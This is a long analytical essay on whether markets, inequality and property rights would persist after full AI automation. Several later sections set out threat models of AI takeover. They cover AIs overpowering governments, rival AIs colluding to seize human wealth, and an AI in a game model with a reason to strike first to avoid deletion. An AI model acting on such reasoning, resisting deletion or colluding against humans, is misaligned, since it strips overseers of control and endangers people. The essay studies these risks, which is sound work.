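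Goldstein and Salib's argument that trade puts resources to their best use comes from the welfare theorems, and it measures value by what people will pay. Competition also encourages innovation, because firms that find better products or methods earn profits and replace firms that stagnate. Many economists who study growth consider innovation the main source of rising living standards. Goldstein and Salib accept that new ideas might run out one day, which would end this advantage, but they also say that discovering a field's basic laws may be only the start, as it was when mathematicians worked out what a computer can compute.

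They don't expect abundance to make prices pointless. Even a person whose wants are nearly satisfied will prefer some goods to others. And if the population keeps growing, each person's share may not be astronomically larger than it is today.

### Whether an AI planner could do better

Goldstein and Salib agree that AI will be better than earlier planners at combining information, but they doubt that it could replace markets as a way of drawing that information out. The economist Daron Acemoglu discusses the same difficulty in a 2023 Khaleej Times column, *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?* Hayek was concerned with knowledge that "cannot enter into statistics", which suggests that even a very powerful language model could not handle it.

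Goldstein and Salib argue that even if an AI planner had all the relevant information, aimed only to maximise welfare and lived in a world with nothing left to invent, it couldn't make a Pareto improvement on a perfect market, because the market outcome would already be efficient. If the planner preferred a different division, a government could reach it with lump-sum transfers. The planner might be cheaper to run, but AI would have made markets cheaper too. In any case, they say, we shouldn't base policy on there being a perfect AI planner.

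This reply compares an ideal planner with an ideal market. As Hammond explains, real governments can't make ideal transfers because they can't observe people's abilities. They have to tax actual income, which gives people a reason to earn less. An AI that knew everyone's abilities and preferences could overcome this problem. But a government could use the same AI to set the transfers and leave everything else to markets, so better information doesn't by itself favour planning.

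Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, challenge Hayek more directly. They argue that AI turns local know-how into data that a head office can copy, and increases how much data it can process. In their model, a firm has *N* similar local managers, and the head office can process information about the operations of *K* of them. Central coordination multiplies the value of each manager's extra effort by λ, and α is the fraction of that value, before multiplication, that a manager could achieve alone. Central ownership is sure to produce more than local ownership if

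λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

If the head office of a chain of 100 cafes can process information about only 25 of them, and α = 0.2, coordination has to make effort about 4.8 times as valuable before central ownership is sure to win. If AI lets the head office process information about all 100, a factor of about 1.2 is enough.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the example of Walmart, which began linking its stores by satellite in 1987 and whose central managers came to decide exactly what each store would stock. But Walmart learns what customers want by recording what they buy at the prices it charges. The example shows that planning can spread inside firms while they still rely on markets to find out what people want, so it is a better reason to expect larger firms than to expect the end of prices. Larger firms may still undermine the case for markets, because the first theorem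 assumes that no firm is big enough to influence prices.

An AI that could read preferences directly would be a greater challenge to the case for markets, because the elicitation argument would lose much of its force. The case would then depend more on innovation and on who can be trusted to run a planned economy. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect unusual preferences to remain hard to predict, at least for some time. They also point out that distance favours local decisions, since a signal between Earth and Mars takes minutes. But that delay would slow prices as much as a planner's orders.

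### Market failures that AI might reduce

No real economy fully meets the conditions of the first theorem, so Goldstein and Salib ask whether market failures will get better or worse in the far future. They worry less about concentrated ownership than many others do, and expect AI to reduce several other failures.

An externality is a cost or benefit to someone outside a deal. Following the economist Ronald Coase, Goldstein and Salib treat externalities as failures to bargain. Suppose Ann's factory earns her 5 units and does 3 units of damage to Bo. If Bo has the right to close it, she can pay him 4 to let it run, and both gain. If she has the right to run it, he won't pay the 5 or more it would take to stop her. Either way the factory runs, which is the efficient result.

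Pollution may affect millions of people, who can't all negotiate with every polluter. The cost of finding partners, agreeing terms and enforcing them is called a transaction cost. Shahidi, Rusak, Manning and colleagues (*The Coasean Singularity?*, 2025) expect AI agents that search and negotiate for people to reduce these costs dramatically, though the agents could also congest markets and help sellers obscure prices. Goldstein and Salib argue that if transaction costs fell close to zero, people would bargain their way out of any inefficient allocation, and the main remaining question would be what each person starts with.

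Who holds the right to decide whether a factory runs could determine whether Bo lives. Suppose the factory earns Ann 12 units and its fumes will kill Bo, who has only 10 units. If Ann has the right to run it, Bo can't buy her out. If Bo has the right to close it, he will refuse any offer to keep it open. Both outcomes are Pareto efficient. If the fumes instead harm only Cy, and neither Ann nor Bo cares, nobody will pay to stop them, however great the harm.

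Making negotiation easier doesn't make people honest, either. Hammond notes that if people have to pay for clean air according to how much they value it, each has a reason to understate that value and let others pay. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that information problems can persist even when transactions are easy.

AI might also measure external costs more accurately, so that governments could tax polluters for the damage they cause. But accurate measurement isn't always enough. Hammond describes a firm that shuts down because of pollution. If the firm is a fishery, another tonne of waste does it no further damage once it has closed. A tax equal to the damage from an extra tonne would then be zero, even if a clean river with a working fishery would be worth far more.

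A larger population could make externalities worse by exposing more people to each one. Goldstein and Salib reply that most harmful externalities are local, while a scientific discovery can help everyone. A $1 trillion research programme would cost 8 billion people $125 each, but 8 trillion people less than 13 cents each.

Markets also neglect the distant future, because today's buyers and sellers don't expect to be alive to see it. Goldstein and Salib expect longer lives to help, since anyone who expects to live for thousands of years has a selfish reason to care about the distant future. They concede that such people would prefer investments whose returns they can keep, which do little for people not yet born. Research is a partial exception, because it can benefit the investor for a very long time and others can use the results too. But longer lives would mostly lead present owners to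 provide for their own future, and later generations would benefit mainly from what those owners left behind.

### Redistribution

Goldstein and Salib accept that more wealth does not always mean more welfare, and their remedy is to tax the rich and transfer money to the poor. On Forethought's podcast, they treat inequality as a comparatively boring problem because they think this solution is already well known.

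In the example, a lump-sum transfer of 40 units from Ann to Bo would produce the equal division. Real taxes usually waste something, but they can still do a lot of good. Suppose half of what the government takes from Ann never reaches Bo. With equal weights, the best policy is still to take 35 units, which leaves Ann with 55 and Bo with 27.5. The economy loses 17.5 units, but the unweighted sum of their utilities is higher than at 90 and 10.

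The calculation assumes a government that is willing and able to tax Ann. It also assumes that Bo's welfare should count as much as hers, which neither welfare theorem implies.

Transfers are harder to arrange for animals, unborn people and digital minds. An animal can't spend money, and an unborn person can't yet receive it. If a digital mind is property, its owner could take whatever the government gave it. All three would need trustees or enforceable rights, and somebody with money, votes or control would have to want them to have that protection.

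## How unequal ownership could become after full automation

In the market between Ann and Bo, Ann's wishes count nine times as much as Bo's because she starts with nine times as much. How a market would use distant galaxies therefore depends on who owns what by then. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), argue that full automation would make ownership more and more unequal unless governments redistributed heavily, mainly through a worldwide tax on capital.

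Trammell and Patel take the core of their argument from the economist Thomas Piketty. In 2013, he claimed that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until a large war or some other shock interrupts it, because the rich save more and earn higher returns on their savings. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, but that his claim will probably hold in the future.

### Why accumulation has held inequality back

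Capital is everything productive apart from labour, such as machines and buildings. So far it has needed workers. A third hammer adds little for someone with two hands, so when owners accumulate machines faster than the workforce grows, each machine earns its owner less. Wages rise, because each worker has more equipment.

Suppose the owners of 100 machines earn $10 a year from each, and then double the number of machines. If workers are scarce, earnings per machine might fall to $4, and the owners' total income would drop from $1,000 to $800. Any one owner still gains by adding machines, but mostly at the expense of other owners.

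If machines can do the workers' jobs, the second hundred machines will be almost as useful as the first. Earnings per machine might fall only to $9, which would raise the owners' income to $1,800. In the extreme case, output is *AK*, where *K* is the amount of capital and *A* is a constant. Each unit of capital then earns *A* no matter how much capital there is, so falling returns no longer slow the growth of large fortunes.

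There is fairly strong evidence that capital and labour have complemented each other. Capital's share of income in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%. Trammell and Patel also cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. They expect AI and robotics to change this eventually. Their claim is about shares of income, and they accept that people might still work after full automation, even for very high wages.

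### From a Gini coefficient of 0.42 to 0.95

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0 to 1. For income, it is the average gap between the incomes of two randomly chosen people, divided by twice the average income. It is 0 if everyone has the same income and almost 1 if one person in a large population has all of it. If a fraction *p* of the population shared all income equally and everyone else had none, the coefficient would be 1 − *p*, so it would be 0.95 if one person in twenty had an equal share of all the income and the rest had none.

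For the United States, Trammell and Patel give an inequality coefficient of 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth.

But poorer people hold a different mix of assets. About half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans is real estate, mostly their own homes, which don't help produce robots or computers. Company shares are more likely to benefit from automation, and far fewer people own many of them. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the public stock that households hold, the next 9% own 39%, the next 40% own 6%, and the bottom half own 1%. These figures give a Gini coefficient of 0.90 even if holdings are equal within each group, so the true figure is probably higher. Ownership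 of private start-ups is even more concentrated.

Trammell and Patel therefore suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at "say, 0.95". They offer this number as an illustration, without deriving it from a model. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

### Whether capital would take all the income

Capital's share of income could rise a long way and then stop. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) argues that labour's share can fall to zero only if machines become perfect substitutes for people in every task, or if capital grows without limit, so that income from it dwarfs the wages workers still earn.

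Unlimited growth requires each additional machine to remain worth buying, no matter how many already exist. Its return has to cover the value the machine loses and compensate savers for waiting, which might take 3% a year. AI hardware can lose value quickly because better models keep replacing it. If it loses 30% a year, a new machine has to earn more than 33% a year. If the return falls below that, capital will stop accumulating, perhaps when it receives 70% or 80% of income.

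However, last year's machine loses value because the same money now buys a better one, so the total capability of the world's machines can keep growing while investors write off the old ones. Albrecht accepts that fast progress has both effects and doesn't claim to know which will be stronger.

His argument makes a labour share of zero look less likely, but inequality could be extreme even if workers still earn part of all income. Suppose capital takes 70% of income, people own it in the same proportions as Americans now own public stock (a Gini coefficient of 0.9), and everyone earns the same wage. Equal wages don't widen the gaps between people, so the Gini coefficient for income would be 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, which equals South Africa's record. It would be higher if the rich also earned higher wages.

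Wages might also hold up because people sometimes want a service from a human being. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, calls the jobs where this matters the relational sector. For example, a machine might do all of a doctor's paperwork and analysis, while patients still pay extra to hear the diagnosis from a person. If machine-made goods become so cheap and plentiful that people stop wanting more of them, most spending could go to scarce human work.

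Imas and his colleagues tested part of this idea by asking people to pay real money for an art print. When only one copy existed, buyers valued a print by a human artist far more than one by an AI. When there were 500 copies, the human print's value fell sharply, but the AI print's value didn't change. Imas thinks buyers were paying partly for a connection with the artist. The result supports the idea that people value human involvement for its own sake, but suggests the extra value shrinks when a product is no longer personal. Imas says nobody has the data to estimate how many jobs people value partly because a human does them.

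Trammell, who took part in the same interview, doubts that such work will dominate spending. He imagines someone in medieval Mongolia trying to predict the effects of automation. That person might have expected people to get all the yurts and yogurt they wanted and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, inventors created new things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed negligible.

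He also expects that the people who save the most will be those whose desire for capital never fades, perhaps because they want to explore the universe or expand their own minds. In the long run they would own most of the wealth, and the economy would mainly produce the machines they wanted. Imas replies that if returns on capital fall, the rich will have less reason to invest and will consume more. But this extra consumption would raise wages only if the rich wanted to buy human services.

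### Unequal saving and unequal returns

A coefficient of 0.95 would be stable only if everyone faced the same tax rate, saved the same share of income, earned the same return and avoided shocks to their wealth. Trammell and Patel expect saving rates and returns to differ between people, and even small differences in either compound into large differences in wealth.

Suppose two people each start with $1 million, and the first person's fortune grows at 5% a year while the second's grows at 7%. After a century, the first fortune is worth about $132 million and the second about $868 million. The second person then owns 87% of their combined wealth, and will own 98% after another century. If both had logarithmic preferences, as Ann and Bo did, the market would weight their wishes equally at the start and 0.87 to 0.13 in the second person's favor after a century.

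Even if both people earned 7%, this gap could arise because one of them spent part of the return. Higher returns would produce it sooner. If capital returned 100% a year, someone who reinvested all of their returns would, after 37 years, be 6.6 times as rich as someone who reinvested 90%.

The rich can also earn more on each dollar. They can afford better advice and buy into young private companies, which often grow fastest. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. One explanation is that companies increasingly depend on secret or unproven technology, which small investors cannot assess. Extreme inequality would reinforce this trend, because a company has little reason to sell shares to the public if the public has hardly any money. AI might make private companies easier to value or help small savers pool their money, but Trammell and Patel doubt that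 the gap in returns will disappear.

Several ways of catching up would disappear, however. Founders who start with little money sometimes build the largest fortunes. If AIs started companies instead, those gains would go to the AIs' owners. Young people could no longer save from their wages. Poor countries have grown by importing equipment that makes their workers more productive, but this would no longer help them catch up if machines did the work. Natural resources would be a poor replacement, since they earn only about 5% of world income.

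### Fortunes that last

Inequality could become permanent even if everyone earned the same return. Scott Alexander summarises this argument by the blogger L Rudolf L in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. If AI does all the work, including starting companies, talent and effort will no longer improve anyone's position. If everyone also has an equally good AI investment adviser, all fortunes will grow at the same rate. Each person's share of the world's wealth will then stay where it was at the transition, and people might owe their importance to a relative who once worked at an AI company.

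Alexander isn't convinced that shares would stay fixed. Governments might tax the largest fortunes, and heirs might divide them. If a billionaire has four children, each of them has four, and the fortune is split equally, every grandchild inherits a sixteenth. But inheritance won't break up every fortune, because some rich people will have few children or leave everything to one heir.

He also points out that the early owners might include nearly everyone alive at the transition. If the government pays each person $50,000 a year and investments grow a thousandfold in the first year, someone who invests half the payment will have $25 million a year later. A thousand years on, even people who started with modest savings could be far richer than those born later. This depends on ordinary people receiving something to invest while returns are still extremely high.

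A patient saver who starts with less can overtake a richer one if everyone has access to the same investments. A fortune that begins at a tenth of another's size but grows at 7% a year instead of 5% will overtake it after about 122 years. If the larger fortune earns the higher return, the smaller one will never catch up unless its owner saves much more.

Attitudes to risk also affect how unequal ownership becomes. Suppose an investment has an equal chance each year of doubling or losing 60%. Its average gain is 20% a year, but one good year and one bad year turn $100 into $80, so someone who always invests everything will very probably end up poor. Someone who invests a third of her money each year and keeps the rest in cash will turn $100 into about $107 over the same two years. This is the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Trammell and Patel explain that if everyone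 has the same saving rate and the same opportunities, people who invest in roughly this way will almost certainly own nearly everything in the long run.

They conclude that the world will belong to those who start out richest, save most, take the right amount of risk, and can commit themselves and their heirs to doing the same. Trusts already let people stop their descendants from spending an inheritance quickly, and AI may make such commitments easier to enforce. None of these traits concerns what the owners want to do with their wealth.

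### Values that grow with their owners' wealth

In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes the same process in terms of values. A value controls a resource, in his sense, if someone is using the resource to serve that value, which might be general happiness or one person's self-interest. Values that concern the future lead people to invest, while other values lead them to spend. The investors' share grows until very patient values control almost everything, and from then on the shares stay fixed.

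Christiano calls this model naive, because the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago seems to have had little predictable effect on the world today. He thinks this is mainly because people are the most important resource, and nobody can control the next generation. Machine intelligence could remove each of the obstacles he lists.

| Why someone with 1% of the world's capital loses influence today | What machine intelligence could change |
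|---|---|
| The next generation forms its own values | Owners could choose the values of new machines |
| Most income goes to wages, so 1% of capital earns only about 0.3% of world income | Someone with 1% of resources would own about 1% of the machines that do the work |
| Governments tax or confiscate wealth and redistribute it | Machines that share the owner's values might gain political representation |
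| Owners die, and their successors want slightly different things | A machine manager could share the owner's values exactly and last indefinitely |

The point about governments is the least secure because it assumes that machines get political rights and that richer owners have more machines on their side. Wealth would then largely determine political power. If only humans voted, they could still redistribute wealth. Christiano considers the overall conclusion plausible but far from certain, and he warns that the transition might also give much of the world's wealth to machines with alien values.

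Patient fanatics would benefit from this process as much as patient altruists. An altruist who spends her fortune relieving poverty now will have less influence over the distant future than one who reinvests it.

### First claims in space

Patient saving would matter less if the first settlers took most of the universe. MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that the first country or company to seize resources in space will keep them indefinitely. By Alexander's count, the galaxy has about 400 billion stars and Earth has 3,000 billionaires, who would each get more than 130 million stars if they divided the galaxy equally.

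Goldstein and Salib respond that Standard Oil and U.S. Steel did not keep their early dominance. They argue that someone who owns most of a resource has no monopoly on ideas for using it. An owner who waits for a better price also gives other people a reason to invent substitutes. If a company becomes too powerful, a democratic government can break it up, as the United States did with Standard Oil.

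They even defend first claims, as long as the claims create clear property rights over medium-sized areas. When everyone owns a resource in common, nobody has much incentive to develop it. When millions of people each own a tiny piece, anyone who wants to use the whole has to negotiate with all of them, and a few can hold out for a high price.

This is a good argument that the first owners need not decide how people eventually use each star, but a weaker argument that their influence will fade. Someone who sells a galaxy at its market price is as rich afterwards as before, just as Ann kept 90% of the wealth after trading energy for land. The galaxy goes to whoever will pay the most for it, which depends partly on how rich they are. Inventors can find substitutes for oil, but it is hard to see what could replace matter and energy in general. Better technology could still help people with small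 holdings do more with them.

The break-up of Standard Oil also depended on a government more powerful than the company. There may be no government powerful enough to break up the holdings of a settler who controls several star systems, or those of the country that sent her.

Alexander suggests on Astral Codex Ten that the owners of new worlds might have to compete for settlers by offering good living conditions. They might instead fill those worlds with their own descendants or people they had designed. Wealth could then be very equal within each world, while the original owners' choices still determined who lived there.

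### What competition selects

Rivalry could also prevent any of these owners from getting the future they want. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. It produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers became more numerous and usually won fights with foragers over territory. Foragers had to move away, take up farming or die, even though early farmers were less well nourished and had more diseases.

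The same could happen in space if settlers who put all their resources into further expansion gradually outcompete those who don't. Digital minds could evolve quickly because their owners could copy and modify them to make better workers. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, digital minds might stop being conscious because consciousness didn't help them compete.

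This goes further than Christiano's model, in which patient owners keep their values while their wealth grows. Such owners could try to avoid Assadi's outcome by expanding as fast as their rivals until they are safe, then pursuing what they value. That works only if they do become safe and their values have not changed by then.

Assadi identifies three things that could protect them or stop the competition: a world government, strong cooperation between separate powers, or a large advantage for defenders over attackers. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, it is at least as likely as the absence of all three. Suppose there is a 70% chance that no world government forms, a 60% chance that cooperation then fails, and a 50% chance that defenders also lack a large advantage in that case. The probability of an evolutionary future is then at least 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21%.

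Assadi argues only that a person must be very confident in at least one of the three protections to dismiss the danger. He doesn't endorse any particular estimate, and he leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be. He also warns against rushing to create a world government to prevent such a future, because a global tyranny would have no outside rivals and might last much longer than past tyrannies.

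## Whether property rights would bind whoever controls the AI

Ann's 90 units out of 100 gave her wishes more weight than Bo's in the market, but only because Bo didn't take them. If Bo acquires machines that Ann can't resist, the use of all 100 units will depend on what he wants, and her 90% will matter only if he chooses to respect it. A market outcome is wealth-weighted only while the people or AIs who could seize resources leave them with their owners. Otherwise, the outcome depends on the values of those who can seize them.

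Whoever controls the AI might also respect some property rights and not others. A controller could let people keep their houses and savings, which are worth almost nothing compared with the resources of space, and ignore all claims to other stars. Most people might live very well, but the controller would decide what happens to nearly everything. Trammell and Patel's forecast about owners of galaxies depends on property rights holding at any scale.

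### The case that ownership would not survive

Property rights last only while some power enforces them, and sceptics expect advanced AI to become stronger than the governments that enforce them now. If the AI, or the few people it obeys, can defeat the state, nothing compels them to honour shares that the company behind the AI issued before it existed. The Aztec rulers owned plenty of gold when the Spanish arrived, but their ownership did not stop the Spanish from taking it.

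This argument doesn't require a hostile AI. An AI that cared equally about everyone might see no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it took charge. An AI that formally respected property could still persuade people to sign away what they own in contracts that a court would uphold.

In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, including the unstated ones, but he doubts the premises. He thinks the one about who holds the capital has problems whether or not the law lets AIs own property. If AIs can't own property, they will find it hard to do business. If they can, the AIs told to seek the best returns will end up with nearly all the capital. He thinks those AIs might well then join together to take what humans have left while respecting each other's property.

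He also finds it strange that an essay recommending heavy taxes on wealth relies on property rights. A tax passed by a legislature differs from a seizure, because the same government protects what the taxpayer keeps. But Mowshowitz's broader point in *Dos Capital* is that if voters stayed in control while inequality became extreme, they would probably redistribute on a massive scale. If they lost control, whoever had taken it would decide how to divide the wealth. Either way, shares bought today would not settle who gets the galaxies.

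All this shows that property rights don't enforce themselves. Whether a powerful AI would gain by ignoring them is a separate question.

### Why the strong might leave property alone

The biologist John Maynard Smith used game theory to explain why animals often respect each other's territory. Suppose a star system is worth 4 to each of two settlers, and losing a fight over it is worth −10. One settler already lives there and will fight to keep it. If the odds are even, the other settler's expected payoff from attacking is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 10 = −3, so she does better to look for an empty system. If her chance of winning is *p*, she gains on average by attacking only when 4*p* − 10(1 − *p*) is positive, or when *p* is above 5/7 (about 71%). Respect for ownership can therefore arise without a government or a sense of justice, but it protects only owners who can hurt an attacker.

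Assadi thinks the weak would have some protection too. Daniel Filan questioned him about this in episode 48 of his podcast AXRP. Assadi's example is Alaska, where all the property is worth around a trillion dollars. The other 49 states have enough votes to amend the Constitution and take it, and the Alaskans couldn't defeat them in a war. He thinks the other states hold back because, if they took it, everyone else would wonder who was next, and people who expect to lose their property have little reason to work.

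As evidence, he cites war communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks confiscated most of Russia's land and factories after 1917. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the confiscations can't account for the whole collapse.

Filan objects that Alaskans do useful work, whereas humans after full automation might do none, in which case taking the humans' wealth would discourage nobody whose work mattered. Assadi replies that newer AIs will keep making older ones obsolete. An obsolete AI would, like the humans, live on its savings, so a rule that the useless lose their property would threaten every AI that expects to be replaced. Even AIs that never became obsolete might not take human property, because weaker AIs could strike or demand higher wages.

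The more humans own, the less the threat of a strike deters the strongest AIs from seizing human property. In an example Filan suggests, the strongest AIs make up 60% of the workforce and weaker AIs the other 40%. If each group's output matches its share, and human property earns more than 40% of all income, the strongest AIs could seize that property, lose everything the weaker AIs produce, and still have more than before. So the threat is weakest in the world Trammell and Patel describe, where human owners receive almost all income.

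The strongest AIs might also replace the strikers with copies of themselves. Assadi answers that the weaker AIs could wreck their computers before anyone seized them, and that small, cheap models may always be the best choice for simple jobs.

Filan also points out that people kill pigs without worrying that AIs might follow their example. Assadi thinks the cases differ because pigs can't keep an agreement, and because most people have never considered that something might succeed them, while AIs will know that better AIs are coming. He compares humans in an AI economy to a man selling ice cream on a beach. The man doesn't understand how Amazon works, yet Amazon doesn't take his ice cream. But Amazon and the ice-cream seller are both subject to a government stronger than either, and the sceptics doubt that the strongest AIs will be.

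### Giving AIs a stake in the law

Dwarkesh Patel wants governments to give AIs good reasons to stay within existing law. In the first post of a series called Classical Liberal AGI, he imagines thousands of firms with both human and AI workers. Humans would start out owning the computers, the capital and the factories. An AI that built its own economy in the desert would grow more slowly than a rival that leased a human-owned car factory, as long as obeying the law wasn't too burdensome.

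Patel compares humans in this economy to pensioners. He estimates that an American with a six-figure income hands over roughly 20% to old people. Few workers would give that much voluntarily, but they pay because becoming an outlaw or moving abroad would be worse. At a tax rate of 99%, they might leave. So Patel wants governments to tax AIs moderately, honor contracts with them and look after their wellbeing.

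Pensioners can vote, however, and workers expect to be old one day. A commenter on Patel's post doubts that any group has ever lost all its economic power and kept its political power. Patel notes that the US government still governs Apple, though nobody writing laws in 1780 foresaw such a company. The commenter replies that governments have always needed human workers, which may stop being true. The advantage of owning the factories would also fade once AIs had built their own. Patel's argument is therefore most convincing about the early years. For the law to last beyond those years, AIs would have to want to keep it for reasons like Assadi's.

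### A game in which trade replaces war

Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that giving AIs the right to trade could prevent a war between humans and AIs. They consider AIs that plan ahead, have goals that partly conflict with ours, and could defeat humanity but might fail. Under present law, such an AI is its company's property. The company can delete or retrain it, and will want to if a replacement would be more useful. The AI then has a reason to strike first, which gives humans a reason to strike before it does. Threatening the AI with punishment does little to deter it, because it already expects to be deleted.

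The table gives the payoffs in their model under three legal systems, with the AI's payoff first. The exact numbers are illustrative.

| What the two sides do | AI has no rights | AI has a right not to be deleted | AI can trade and own property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are hostile | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Only the AI is hostile | 5,000 / 0 | 5,000 / 0 | 5,000 / 0 |
| Only humans are hostile | 0 / 5,000 | 1,500 / 3,500 | 0 / 5,000 |
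| Both are peaceful | 3,000 / 3,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 | over 5,000 each |

Without rights, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000, although peace would have given them 3,000 each.

If the AI has a right not to be deleted, then when humans are hostile and the AI is not, humans exploit its labour instead of destroying it. The AI prefers this because it gets 1,500 by obeying and would get 1,000 by fighting. But this peace depends on the exact numbers. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. If conflict destroys a little more, leaving only 3,999 to divide, no division can satisfy both. The AI also has reason to doubt that humans will keep honouring a right that costs them money.

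If courts enforce contracts, each trade in the model is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has 5,001, slightly more than it could get from a successful attack. A human might, for example, supply computing time in return for a new vaccine. Salib and Goldstein would also let AIs own property, because otherwise someone could confiscate what the AIs earned. They would let AIs sue people who harm them, because otherwise a human could get better terms by making threats.

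War is still possible under these rights. A side that expects the other to attack still does better by attacking, so mutual attack remains an equilibrium. If a long series of trades would be worth 10,000 to each side, trading is the better bet for a side that sees more than a one-in-six chance that the other will trade too. If the series is worth only 5,001, that side has to be 99.9% sure.

The model also ignores impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges were needed, but this holds only if the parties are patient enough. If each exchange is worth 0.06% less than the one before it, even an endless series is worth only 3/0.0006, or 5,000, which is the total the model gives the winner of an attack. With one exchange a day, that is a discount of about 20% a year. The model also keeps the winner's total at 5,000 however much the two sides have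 accumulated. A real winner would keep its own gains and take the loser's, so growing wealth could make an attack more tempting.

Humans must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She saves money by paying an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay humans to maintain its servers, because people don't need chips to live. An AI short of energy would not have this reason to hire people, since they use energy too, and it might prefer to let them starve.

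Assadi's argument doesn't depend on humans working, so it still applies if nobody wants to hire them. But it lacks the benefit that makes peace worthwhile in Salib and Goldstein's model, so it has to rely on AIs' fears about their own property.

### One AI that obeys its developer

Suppose one company builds an AI far stronger than anything else in the world, and it does whatever the company's leaders intend. No stronger successor threatens the AI unless the leaders build one, and no other workers could hurt it by going on strike, so Assadi's argument fails. Salib and Goldstein explicitly set aside AIs that could reliably overpower humanity, since these may need nothing from us. Patel's competing firms don't exist in this case either.

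Outside shareholders would then keep their claims only if the company's leaders wanted them to. The leaders might want this because, until their position is secure, they may need help from officials and investors who want to keep their own property. If several leaders share control, they will also need a way to divide the gains. They could divide them in proportion to existing shareholdings because each leader expects the others to accept that.

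But an equal split among the people who control the AI is at least as obvious, and if the largest shareholders were not among them, many would prefer it. They might each take a region of space, agree not to interfere with one another, and have their AIs enforce the agreement. They would then still respect property rights among themselves, but everyone else's shares would be worthless.

### Several rival AIs

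Now suppose there are several AIs of roughly equal strength, which may have goals of their own or obey different governments and companies. The example of the two settlers suggests that these rivals would often respect each other's holdings, because they would lose too much by fighting. But the premise that their agreement would also cover people who can't fight is doubtful.

The rivals could adopt a rule that protects AIs' property but not humans'. As long as the line between AIs and humans stayed clear, none of the rivals would need to fear losing their own property next. Salib and Goldstein mention that Edward I expelled the Jews from England when his loans from them came due. Christian landowners had little reason to think that the same would happen to them.

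Assadi would reply that AIs also differ from each other, and a later generation might draw the line somewhere else. That possibility is a reason for caution, but a weaker one if existing AIs can upgrade themselves and never become obsolete. Filan thinks AIs will probably be easier to upgrade than people, because their designers can plan for upgrades.

People would be safer if one of the rivals had its own reason to defend them. A government that still answered to its citizens might use its AI to protect their property, and anyone who wanted to seize that property would then have to risk war with an equally powerful rival. The protection would last only as long as the government remained strong and loyal to its citizens.

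### Many AIs that own property

Millions of AIs with savings, shares and contracts would have much to lose from a general collapse of property rights. Assadi wants to give AIs with lasting goals of their own the right to hold property, make contracts, earn wages and refuse work. He told Filan that models such as Claude Opus 4.5 did not yet qualify.

A company would have little reason to build an AI that kept all its wages. Assadi suggests that developers could train AIs to hand over their wages willingly, or that the law could entitle developers to a share. If developers relied on training, only companies that knew how to align their AIs would profit, which would discourage other companies from building AIs. He accepts that his proposal would matter much less if alignment were guaranteed forever, but he expects AIs' values to drift and wants property rights in place before they do.

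Property rights could well survive in this case, but humans might not keep owning most of the property. Suppose humans start with 99% of all wealth, which grows at 5% a year, and AIs start with 1%, which grows at 10%. After about 99 years, the AIs will own half. The humans will be around 125 times as rich as at the start, and nobody will have stolen anything from them, but the AIs' wishes will carry half the weight in the market.

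Something similar happened to Europe's landed aristocracy. When the industrial revolution began, landowners held much of the capital and most of the political power. Many kept their land and some of their descendants are still rich, but most of the new wealth went to people who built factories and railways. Landowners could have invested in these, but nobody could easily buy a share of every new business, and founders who needed little outside money kept most of the gains from theirs. Human investors might have the same difficulty in an economy that AIs run.

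Unlike the aristocracy, people might have completely loyal AI agents that were as capable as the independent AIs. With such agents, they could find the same investments and keep their share of total wealth, so human wealth would depend on alignment after all.

### Writing property into an AI's instructions

Developers who wanted an AI to respect property would have to define what that means. The simplest instruction is to obey the law, including tax law. Property rights would then depend on what legislatures and courts decide, so the instruction offers no protection if the AI's controller also controls those institutions. The instruction may also be too weak, because an AI that never steals won't necessarily stop others from stealing. OpenAI, for example, instructs its models in its published specification not to act as enforcers of law or morality. That is sensible for an office assistant,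 but owners of distant property would need an AI that defends it.

An instruction to obey the company's board would give shareholders some influence, since they elect the board, but it wouldn't protect anyone else's property. A more ambitious approach would give the AI a register of who owns what, with rules for changing it. Someone would have to decide whether a sale is valid if a far more capable mind talked the seller into it, and who owns a galaxy that nobody has reached. The rules might also ban owners from torturing the minds on their property, and let inspectors check. Training would then have to make the AI follow these rules in new kinds of situations, which current methods can't guarantee.

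Whether property rights held would also depend on who could change the AI's instructions. Suppose the AI follows the latest version that carries the company's digital signature. Whoever holds the signing key could wait until the AI was powerful enough to defeat any opponent, and then delete the rules about property. The company could make this harder by requiring several people with conflicting interests to approve every change, and by letting all of them read the AI's logs. Everyone else's property would then be safe unless those people agreed to take it.

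## Control by one person or a small group

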